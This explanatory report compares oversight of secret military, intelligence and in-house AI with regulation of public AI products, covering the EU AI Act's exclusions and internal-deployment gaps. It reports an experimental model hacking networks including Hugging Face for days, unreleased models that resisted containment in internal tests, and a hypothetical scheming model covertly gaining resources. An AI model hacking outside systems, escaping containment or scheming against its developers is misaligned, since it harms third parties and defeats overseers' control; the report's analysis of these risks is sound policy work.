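# The limits of governing AI developed in secret, compared with public AI products

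## What counts as a secret AI system, and why are some kept secret?

A secret AI system is one whose existence, abilities, uses or safety record someone deliberately withholds from the public. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the companies that build the most capable commercial models all run such systems. A public-facing product, by contrast, is one that people or organisations outside the developer can buy or use. Most AI law applies to products, and customers, researchers, competitors and courts can see when a product fails. Secrecy removes most of those observers, so anyone who wants to govern a secret system has to find substitutes for them.

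These systems are mostly frontier models, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Many are large language models, programs that analyse information and generate, translate and summarise text. Developers train a model by using computers to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits a vast set of examples. They often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. A company can deploy a model, or put it to use, for the public, for a single customer or only for its own staff, without having to sell it. A finished model can therefore write code or sort intelligence data for months before anyone outside hears of it.

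### Four kinds of secret system

Some states classify the AI systems they build, meaning the government restricts knowledge of them to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, has a research programme called Sentient. The NRO's fact sheet, *Sentient Program* (2019), is partly blacked out, but the legible passages describe software that merges data from many kinds of sensor, tries to predict new activity and automatically directs further data collection.

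Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, set out to train its own language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, cites one source who put the training material at 100 billion words of Arabic. The unit chose to build its own model because OpenAI had refused to let it install the model behind ChatGPT on an offline military network, and because existing models could handle only standard Arabic, not the spoken dialects.

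More often now, a state has a commercial model adapted for its use. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced versions of Claude that only people working in classified environments can use. Anthropic says these models went through the same safety testing as its others but "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The public can therefore study a closely related model without learning how the classified one behaves. The Pentagon routinely runs commercial frontier models on its classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted a senior official as saying that about 90% of the classified work on Anthropic's models had already moved to other suppliers.

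Companies also keep models for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and finished its Voice Engine in late 2022 but did not make it available until early 2024. Stix and colleagues suspect that in-house models run with weaker safeguards than public ones, though they call this comparison speculative. Researchers at these companies commonly experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and which the companies do not offer to the public. Outsiders do not know how widely these models are used in everyday company work.

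The remaining case is the undeclared project, in which a state or company hides AI development from those entitled to know of it, such as the other parties to an agreement limiting AI. Such projects are hidden mainly from foreign governments, though citizens may know no more than those governments do. A project that stays hidden cannot be cited as an example, so the usual comparison is with the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War.

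### Deep and shallow secrets

These cases differ in what is hidden. Anthropic advertised Claude Gov, but the agencies' particular uses of it are classified. With Unit 8200's model, the existence of the system was itself largely hidden. An officer had mentioned it in a little-noticed lecture, but most people learned of it only when journalists confirmed it with three security sources. The army then declined to answer specific questions.

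In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) distinguishes between shallow and deep state secrets. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding information and can roughly guess what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that nobody else can learn about it, check it or influence its use. Most secrets fall somewhere in between. Pozen measures depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. The sort of person matters a good deal. If an intelligence agency tells even a few Justice Department lawyers about a plan, the secret becomes shallower, because those lawyers are responsible for upholding the law and may object.

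A secret's depth also depends on how broadly one describes it. Pozen gives the example of the atomic bomb. Every American in wartime expected the government to be developing weapons, so the programme looks shallow when described in those general terms. It looks deep when described as a nuclear weapons programme, because hardly anyone could have expected that. Frontier AI has the same ambiguity. It is common knowledge that the leading companies hold unreleased models, but only a few dozen people may know that a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing.

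Pozen wrote about governments, so the framework needs some adjustment for companies. A person's claim to information from a private firm is weaker than a citizen's claim on the state, and has to rest on the risks the firm creates for others rather than on citizenship. The distinction applies to companies easily enough, since Pozen took it from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who devised it for disputes between private parties.

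How deeply a secret is kept is a poor guide to whether it hides wrongdoing, though. Pozen expects illegal programmes to be kept more deeply secret than legal ones, other things being equal, but the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct. People may know that a file exists but be unable to find out that it records a crime.

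### What an overseer needs

To oversee a secret system, a regulator, legislative committee, court or foreign government checking compliance with a treaty needs to know that the system exists, see evidence about it, have authority over it, and be able to impose consequences.

Deep secrecy prevents oversight from starting, because overseers cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but it offers little help here. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) observes that requesters struggle to ask for records they do not know exist.

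Evidence is harder to get for AI than for most secret programmes. An overseer of an ordinary covert operation can read the orders and question the people who gave them. With AI, the people in charge may not know why the system produced a given answer. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this combination of government secrecy and opaque AI the double black box. Christopher Scolese (2026) acknowledged a similar problem at his own agency in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, a speech he gave as director of the NRO. He said that when software fuses data from several sources, its conclusions are not always immediately verifiable, and somebody may have deliberately obscured the underlying measurements. An inspector who sees only a summary has even more difficulty checking those conclusions than an operator with full access. The timing of disclosure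 also matters. Pozen would still call an assassination plot a deep secret if the public learned of it the day after the killing, because by then nobody could influence the decision.

People can know about a secret AI system without having any authority over it, and journalists are the clearest example. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a specification that The Intercept obtained only by suing under FOIA. The Intercept could publish the requirement but could not order the Pentagon to change it.

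An overseer who cannot stop a system, cut its funding or penalise anyone can only give advice, and imposing consequences requires someone to hold responsible. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that it was already difficult to establish who was at fault for an unlawful decision made in secret, and that AI adds the question of who answers for a serious algorithmic error.

### The case for secrecy

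Some secrecy about AI protects people other than the developer, most straightforwardly by making theft harder. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it, and can use it without the developer's restrictions. Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups and commercial competitors among the possible thieves, whose targets could also include architecture details and training methods. A developer that published its training methods and security arrangements would help all of them. The risk of theft is a strong reason to guard weights and technical details, but a much weaker reason to withhold safety test results, which would not usually help anyone copy the model.

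Military and intelligence users also have to think about countermeasures, because a system that searches satellite data for signs of hidden activity works best against an opponent who does not know which signs it looks for. Scolese told his audience that adversaries keep developing "sophisticated means to camouflage their capabilities or actions", and knowing what Sentient responds to would help them avoid it. Yet in the same speech he described many of the agency's uses of AI, from spotting anomalies in spacecraft to summarising data for analysts, and said that the NRO had declassified some of its architectural concepts and development plans. The agency evidently thinks it can disclose the general purposes of its AI without revealing the details.

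Another argument for state secrecy, which Pozen counts among the standard defences, is that it protects privacy. This argument applies awkwardly to Unit 8200's model. Publishing the training data would again expose the people whose conversations the unit intercepted, which is a good reason not to release it, but that reason exists only because the unit collected the data.

The most persuasive recent example concerns findings that would be dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings,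 tightened security around their most capable models and declined to publish their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

Withholding the method makes sense because a mathematical weakness cannot be fixed with a software update. Everyone who relies on the affected cryptography has to move to something else, and the two companies had planned to take several years to do so before they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Publishing the method before the move is complete would help attackers target systems whose owners had no defence ready. The companies justified looking for such weaknesses by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time, and that others will find the same flaws whether or not American laboratories search for them.

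If rivals are likely to make the same discovery, that supports doing the research, but it also limits the argument for secrecy, because concealment can only delay them. Nor could the companies keep the matter deeply secret for long and still protect anyone, because people will not hurry to replace their cryptography unless they know there is a reason to. So the existence of the weaknesses became public while the method stayed hidden. In Pozen's terms, a deep secret became a shallow one, which fits his general conclusion that the good arguments for state secrecy are much harder to extend to deep secrets. There is a reasonable case for a short period of deep secrecy beforehand, since knowing that an attack exists may help a capable adversary work out where to look. Outsiders cannot tell how long that period lasted, because the companies are also withholding the exact dates of discovery.

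### Reasons that serve the developer

Other motives, most ordinarily commercial advantage, mainly benefit the party keeping the secret. Stix and colleagues argue that a company whose AI could do the work of its own researchers might earn more by using it in-house than by selling access, and that releasing it would help competitors catch up. On that reasoning, the best models could never be released. Protecting a lead is legitimate, but the public gains little from the secrecy and may bear some of the risk.

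A less respectable motive for secrecy is avoiding embarrassment. Pozen notes that someone who hides even the existence of a secret may have more than usual to be ashamed of, and secrecy also makes it easier for officials to pursue personal or partisan gain. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* gives the Gulf of Tonkin incident as an example. The White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers, and Congress gave President Johnson open-ended authorisation to use force, which it would probably have refused if more members had known the truth.

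In practice these motives mix, and outsiders cannot easily separate them. In the cryptography statement, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they do not give the dates. Withholding the dates may deny rivals a clue about the pace of the research, but it also prevents anyone without access from checking whether the reports were prompt. The statement gives no separate reason for leaving the dates out.

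The same uncertainty now surrounds the leading companies' most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some want training to stop altogether. The sources are anonymous, and employees alarmed enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But other evidence also points to a gap between public and private models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models found the cryptographic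 weaknesses.

Danger is a serious reason not to sell a model, but a weaker reason to keep using it privately. As an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Danger is hardly a reason to conceal that the model exists or how it performed in safety tests, because a company can refuse to release a model and still tell a regulator or the public what went wrong when its staff tried to control it.

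## Why are AI products sold to the public easier to regulate?

A company that sells an AI product usually takes on a legal duty by selling it. If the product then fails in public view, the people it harms can sue, and a regulator can fine the company or take the product off the market.

### From sale to sanction

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own names. It places others on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A provider's duties mostly begin when it first makes a system available in the EU ("placing on the market") or supplies it for first use, including the provider's own use ("putting into service"). Article 2 of the Act, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts research and testing that come before either event, though other EU laws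 still apply to them.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, bans providers from marketing or supplying certain AI systems. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, commonly called "nudification" apps, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. It applies if the system's purpose is to make this material, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get it to do so and the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. Developing the underlying technical ability remains legal, so a company can keep a model in its laboratory that it could not legally offer to customers.

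The history of the ban also shows how failures come to light. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok a picture-editing feature. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how users made huge numbers of sexualised fake images of women and girls and shared them directly on the social network X. Authorities began investigating X almost immediately. EU lawmakers agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026 (Euronews, 2026), and the amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The ban, which carries fines, became law less than a year after the first visible harm, and nobody had to leak anything because the evidence was on a public website.

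Researchers can also test public products for failures, since anyone can open an account. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) mentions that the watchdog group Common Sense Media checked OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens and concluded that some of its protections do not work as intended. Competitors also have reasons to watch one another, because a company that has accepted an expensive duty would rather its rivals accept it too. Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, then quickly urged its rivals to adopt similar ones.

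Once people know about a harm, somebody can sue. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue on behalf of its residents. The eight allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about how safe it was. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change the product. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children, including parental controls, and will keep improving them.

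These states rely on consumer protection statutes, which forbid any business to deceive its customers, so they needed no special law on AI. Florida, which sued in June, also claims negligence and product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Private plaintiffs have sued too. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives an unofficial count of around 80 injury claims and state suits against OpenAI.

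The sanctions can be large. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the nudification ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Meta's August settlement of claims by nearly every American state cost it $18 billion, according to Fortune. Companies may also make changes before anyone orders them to. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some chatbot companies were already revising their policies in case they were investigated. OpenAI released its teenage version in August, two months after Florida sued and a group of attorneys general began demanding information, which suggests but does not prove that it was responding to pressure.

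The October lawsuits also involve systems that OpenAI never sold. In July an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and the later lawsuits cite rogue "cyberhacking agents" as further evidence of recklessness. Some of the states want the courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI's public product gives the states a basis for suing. They argue that OpenAI deceived ChatGPT's users about its safety testing, and a developer with no customers would have made them no promises about testing. It also mattered that the model damaged another company, which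 had good reason to notice.

### Where the chain breaks for a state system

*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) explains why armed forces escape most of these pressures. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, is replying to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology. They expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions resist change and mistakes are expensive. They already treat military AI as an exception, and Sullivan explains why it is one.

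A business that might have to pay for a product's failures has a reason to hold it back until it works. Doctors, for instance, hesitate to rely on AI tools that are not yet standard practice, because they may be liable if a patient is harmed. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy instead pushes its staff to move quickly. Sullivan notes that it treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI, and that it puts at risk the budgets of exercises and experiments that do not make meaningful use of AI. Defence departments can also use fast-track or classified purchasing for urgent needs, which gives outsiders one less chance to ask questions. A sale to the public triggers most product law, and no such sale takes place here.

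Failures are also harder to notice when the military uses AI in secret. "When a chatbot fabricates legal citations, the judge notices," Sullivan writes, but a wrongly chosen military target may never be recognised as a mistake, even by the people who chose it. Israel's army used AI tools called Lavender and Habsora to increase the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The tools' accuracy is unknown and hotly disputed. People on the ground know that a bomb fell, but not whether software recommended the target or what data it used. Soldiers and analysts often lack reliable information about what happened after a strike, and they have reasons to record it as a success. Military researchers attribute about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. This problem long predates these tools, but identifying targets faster could make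 it worse.

Suing is difficult for reasons of law as well as evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, American courts let the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Other doctrines limit when anyone can claim damages from the government, and judges tend to defer to officials on security questions.

Even a failure that everyone acknowledged might do little harm to the responsible institution. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so it could tolerate a disappointing result from one of them. Taxpayers would bear the loss. Civilians in a war zone suffer a different kind of harm, which Sullivan shows can grow without anyone breaking a rule. The law of armed conflict requires a commander to judge each strike separately, weighing its expected civilian harm against its military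 advantage. If software finds many more lawful targets, every strike can pass that test while the total number of civilian deaths rises steeply, and a court that examined each decision in full would find no violation.

Parts of this contrast are overstated. Consumer AI companies also harm other people, which is much of what the eight states accuse OpenAI of doing, and they too race each other to release products. Civilian failures aren't always visible either, since a job applicant rejected by a biased program may see only a rejection email. The civilian case differs because the applicant can find a lawyer, who can demand the records, and the employer may have to pay. Sullivan's points about secrecy and liability are therefore stronger than his point about speed.

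Civilian government AI falls between secret systems and public products, and the US inventory of federal AI shows how much a state can disclose about its own use. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 40 agencies listed roughly 3,600 uses of AI for that year. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which compiles the list, leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Some of the 70% growth reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects.

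The list is imperfect, but outsiders can criticize it. Agencies must label "high-impact" uses, which have to meet minimum standards for managing risk. They marked 110 entries as uses that looked high-impact but on examination were not. Agencies usually justified this by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution objected that this relies on an extremely narrow definition. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards the year before. The list has no entries from the Pentagon, so outsiders cannot criticize the Pentagon's uses of AI in the same way.

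OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* bases the exclusion on the system as well as the agency. A civilian department may omit any AI that forms part of a national security system. It must list its other AI uses, even those the public never encounters, and it may not withhold an entry to hide illegality or avoid embarrassment. OMB also asks agencies to report whenever they waive a risk-management requirement, and this rule does cover the Department of Defense, though not the intelligence agencies. Even when an agency withholds a use from the public list, it must publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each. Congress and journalists learn very little about a system from these counts, but they do learn that there are waivers to ask about.

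### What European law excludes

Besides the pressures and habits Sullivan describes, EU law itself separates military from civilian AI. Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts systems to the extent that someone markets, supplies or uses them, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. It also covers a system that nobody supplies within the EU if people there use its output only for those purposes, for example when an ally shares an analysis produced abroad. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change this paragraph.

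The word "exclusively" limits the Act's military exclusion. The Act does not apply to a system that a company sells only to armies. If the company also sells the system to a police force, it must comply with the Act, but the army can still use the system for military purposes without following the Act. Recital 24, the part of the preamble that explains the exclusion, describes both situations. Its opening sentence omits "exclusively" and, read alone, could suggest that any military use exempts a system. The rest of the recital contradicts that reading, and in EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

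Recital 24 also brings a military system within the Act when someone uses it for another purpose, such as policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily. The organisation using it for the new purpose is then responsible for ensuring that it complies.

The AI Act's national security exclusion may be broader than EU case law allows. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou makes this argument in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), citing a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had challenged rules that required communications companies to retain data on their customers. The Court held that governments escape EU law on national security grounds only when they act entirely by themselves. If they impose obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. The AI Act makes no such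 distinction between public and private bodies, so Vogiatzoglou concludes that it arguably conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above it.

That argument is open to challenge, though, because the Court was interpreting an older directive on privacy in communications, and EU lawmakers do not have to regulate everything they have the power to regulate. Until somebody brings a case about the AI Act itself, Article 2(3) applies as written.

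The judgment also defines national security, which the Act does not. The Court described it as a state's overriding interest in keeping its core functions working and its society safe from the gravest dangers, and gave terrorism as an example of a threat. It distinguished such threats from the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime, which belongs to public security. Most police and border work concerns public security, so the AI Act applies to it. The distinction is hard to apply because a threat can move from one category to the other, and a manufacturer cannot know at the time of sale which category a customer's future work will fall into. The Verfassungsblog article cites the scandal over Pegasus, a spyware program, as a precedent for governments stretching the meaning of national security to avoid EU scrutiny.

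EU data protection law can still apply to some AI systems that the AI Act does not cover. It has its own exemption for national security, but the Court reads that exemption narrowly. For example, the law can apply when an intelligence agency's AI system processes personal data that an internet provider first collected.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty with similar exclusions. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) commits its parties to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely, with no such understanding.

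Babická and Giacomin's *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* criticises both provisions but points out that they do not suspend human rights law. The older European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for security or defence. It lets governments restrict certain rights on security grounds when the restriction is lawful and necessary, and its rules on wartime exceptions only make sense if it applies in wartime. Someone harmed by a military AI system may therefore have a claim under the older treaty, though not under the AI convention.

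The AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel were among the first to sign. Signatories are not bound to carry out the treaty until they ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

### One model, four users

To see how these rules fit together, suppose a European company trains an image-recognition model and builds three systems from it. A hospital buys one to find tumours in scans. A police force buys another to match faces in recorded street footage against a list of suspects. An army buys the third to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and later passes it to the border guard, which uses it to detect people crossing at night.

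Three of these uses are "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before they sell it. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties, so the rules that apply today differ from those that will apply in two years.

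| User | Status under the AI Act | Main rules in December 2026 | What comes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | High-risk, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Medical device law and data protection law | High-risk duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Police force | High-risk, as remote biometric identification | Data protection law for police, and the Act's restrictions on live facial recognition if the force goes beyond recordings | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
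| Army | Excluded, if the company supplies this system only for military purposes | The law of armed conflict and the army's own purchasing and testing rules | No duties under the Act |
| Border guard | High-risk, as a system for detecting people in border control | Data protection law and fundamental rights law | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |

The army's row depends on whether the company sells the army a separate system. If it sold the same system to the police and the army, it would lose the exclusion and have to comply as a provider. Vogiatzoglou predicts in a Verfassungsblog article that suppliers will make two kinds of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Making both may be expensive enough to discourage some suppliers, and a company that builds a single compliant system for everyone would give the army a better-documented product than the law requires.

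The public would not learn the same amount about each of the other three. The Act generally requires providers to register high-risk police and border systems in an EU database, but these entries go into a closed section that only the authorities can read. Even where the Act applies, state users get more secrecy than a bank or an employer would.

The transfer to the border guard is the hardest step. The border guard becomes responsible for a system that someone else designed for a different purpose. To show compliance, it would need to know what images the company used for training and where the system tends to fail. The Digital Omnibus requires an original provider to give such information, including known limitations, and access for testing to a company or agency that takes over the provider's role. A provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that nobody is to turn its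 system into a high-risk one. It is also doubtful whether the duty applies to a company whose only sale was to an army, since the Act did not apply to that sale. The army may also have classified its records of how the system performed.

In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a military system only when it reaches civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or what they assumed during development. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that military systems have already passed through procurement, certification and operational standards that are, in his words, "de facto mandatory". Both can be right, because an army may have thoroughly tested whether the software can find a vehicle in the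 desert without testing whether it mistakes a family with luggage for a group of smugglers.

The border guard would not have to meet any of the high-risk requirements until December 2027. It might also claim that the exclusion still applies because its work concerns national security. That argument should fail for routine border control under the Court's definition, but someone would have to find out about the transfer before they could challenge it.

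### How far the contrast holds

Public products are not always well regulated, and can be on sale for years before the main safeguards apply to them. The high-risk duties for uses such as policing, border control and recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities meant to enforce them. It also confirmed a grace period. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. The Act as first passed made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

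NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which did the research for Green members of the European Parliament, found that the ten sites had attracted more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. The only site that appeared to be offline was governed by Estonian law. One afternoon is too short a test of any law, and the European Commission had already sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they keep such tools from spreading. But a website whose owners are anonymous or abroad can ignore a fine that would deter a large company.

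Removing the sites would not remove the technology either. A ban on a named app does not stop another developer from downloading the underlying model and putting it behind a new website. Hugging Face's rules already forbid non-consensual sexual images, but an audit by the research group AI Forensics, reported by The Next Web, found that only 3% of the hosted tools it examined moderated their output.

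Litigation is also slow. Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot, against the company behind Character.AI, in 2026, more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. The October suits may take years more, and the states could lose.

Armed forces have controls that consumer products lack. They test equipment before accepting it, train its operators, and have a chain of command that can order a unit to stop using it. A well-run army could easily know more about the weaknesses of its software than a careless start-up knows about its own.

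Outsiders cannot tell whether a particular army is well run in this respect, but they can measure quite precisely how badly the nudification ban is working. Researchers did so by visiting ten websites, and within a day politicians were using the result to demand enforcement. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament. Nobody could run a similar check on the military AI projects that the EU funds through its European Defence Fund, such as an €18 million programme to develop AI that adapts to battlefields where data is scarce. According to Besliu, no single EU institution has the authority to track what happens to those systems after the projects end.

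## How far can regulators and outside assessors see into models that companies keep in-house?

Most AI law applies when a company sells a model, so it usually doesn't cover models used only in-house. However, the EU's rules can apply to some unreleased models, California already requires large developers to report on theirs, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside assessors access. Regulators still learn about in-house models mostly from summaries that the companies write themselves, and no American state requires an independent check before 2028.

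### What changes when a model stays in-house

The public uses a released model through an interface that limits and records what people do, and the company has usually trained that version to refuse harmful requests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how conditions inside the company can differ. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and some can rewrite its standing instructions. The model may be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers, start training runs and call on other models for help. An employee could cause harm with such a system deliberately or by writing careless instructions. Assessors who test the safety of the public version therefore learn little about the in-house one, even when both run on the same weights.

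Much of this in-house work goes into building the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI was generating about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Kwon and Casper argue that the public has a stake in models kept in-house even if every released product is safe, because those models help determine what a company releases next and how soon.

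Stix and colleagues worry that a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, might do a company's AI research without anyone noticing the problem, and gain access to more and more resources. They also fear that rapid AI self-improvement in secret could give one company enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but in each the danger would arise before any product reached the market.

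In-house use can affect the public directly too. Elon Musk has written that Grok would read every post and watch every video on X, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. Grok would then arrange the feeds even of people who never opened the chatbot.

### Three gaps and a circular problem

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with the California and New York laws and a federal bill and found three gaps in all of them: unclear scope, fixed checkpoints for systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information.

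The scope of the rules is unclear because they are written for companies that develop a model and then deploy it. A model that writes code for its successor is in development and in use at the same time, so the company can plausibly describe that work as either research or ordinary operations.

Testing at set points works better for public products than for in-house models. Customers want software that behaves consistently from week to week, so companies release models in distinct versions, and assessors can test each version when it is released. In-house, engineers can retrain a model every day, connect it to new tools, or copy it and adapt the copies to different jobs, so an assessment may not describe the model as it is after the day of the test.

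As for information, an in-house model has no outside users to report its failures, so regulators hear about it mainly from the company.

This last gap creates a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers a system, then demands information about it, checks that information and penalises any breach. With an in-house model, the regulator may be unable to take the first step, because it needs facts such as how much computing power went into the model and what staff use it for, and it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

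Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from any developer of advanced AI, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban companies from deploying a model without complying, but it only counts a model as deployed once it leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the rules for years with a purely in-house model, and that nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

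Any regulator can name the leading AI developers without special powers, but it cannot list the models each developer is currently running or say what those models can do. A right to request documents therefore does not help much, because officials do not know which documents exist.

### European law

The AI Act can apply indirectly to a model that nobody sells. A company that starts relying on its own AI system for work in the EU has probably put it into service under Article 3(11), which ends the Article 2(8) exemption for research and testing. Another exemption, in Article 2(6), has no time limit and applies to systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read it as covering models that safety researchers build to study bad behaviour, but not a model that speeds up the development of a commercial product. Nobody has yet tested this reading in court.

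These articles deal with AI systems, meaning complete applications, whereas the Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the same recital excludes a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for the next public release looks essential to a product, unlike one that summarises staff meetings. A good deal of research falls between these cases because it may or may not lead to a product, and a company would have good reason to interpret the exclusion broadly. A company that runs its model only on American servers for American staff might not even be putting it into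 service in the EU.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what companies should do once the EU AI Act covers a model. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They must also give the EU's AI Office a framework describing their safety processes in general terms, and report serious incidents, even those involving unreleased models.

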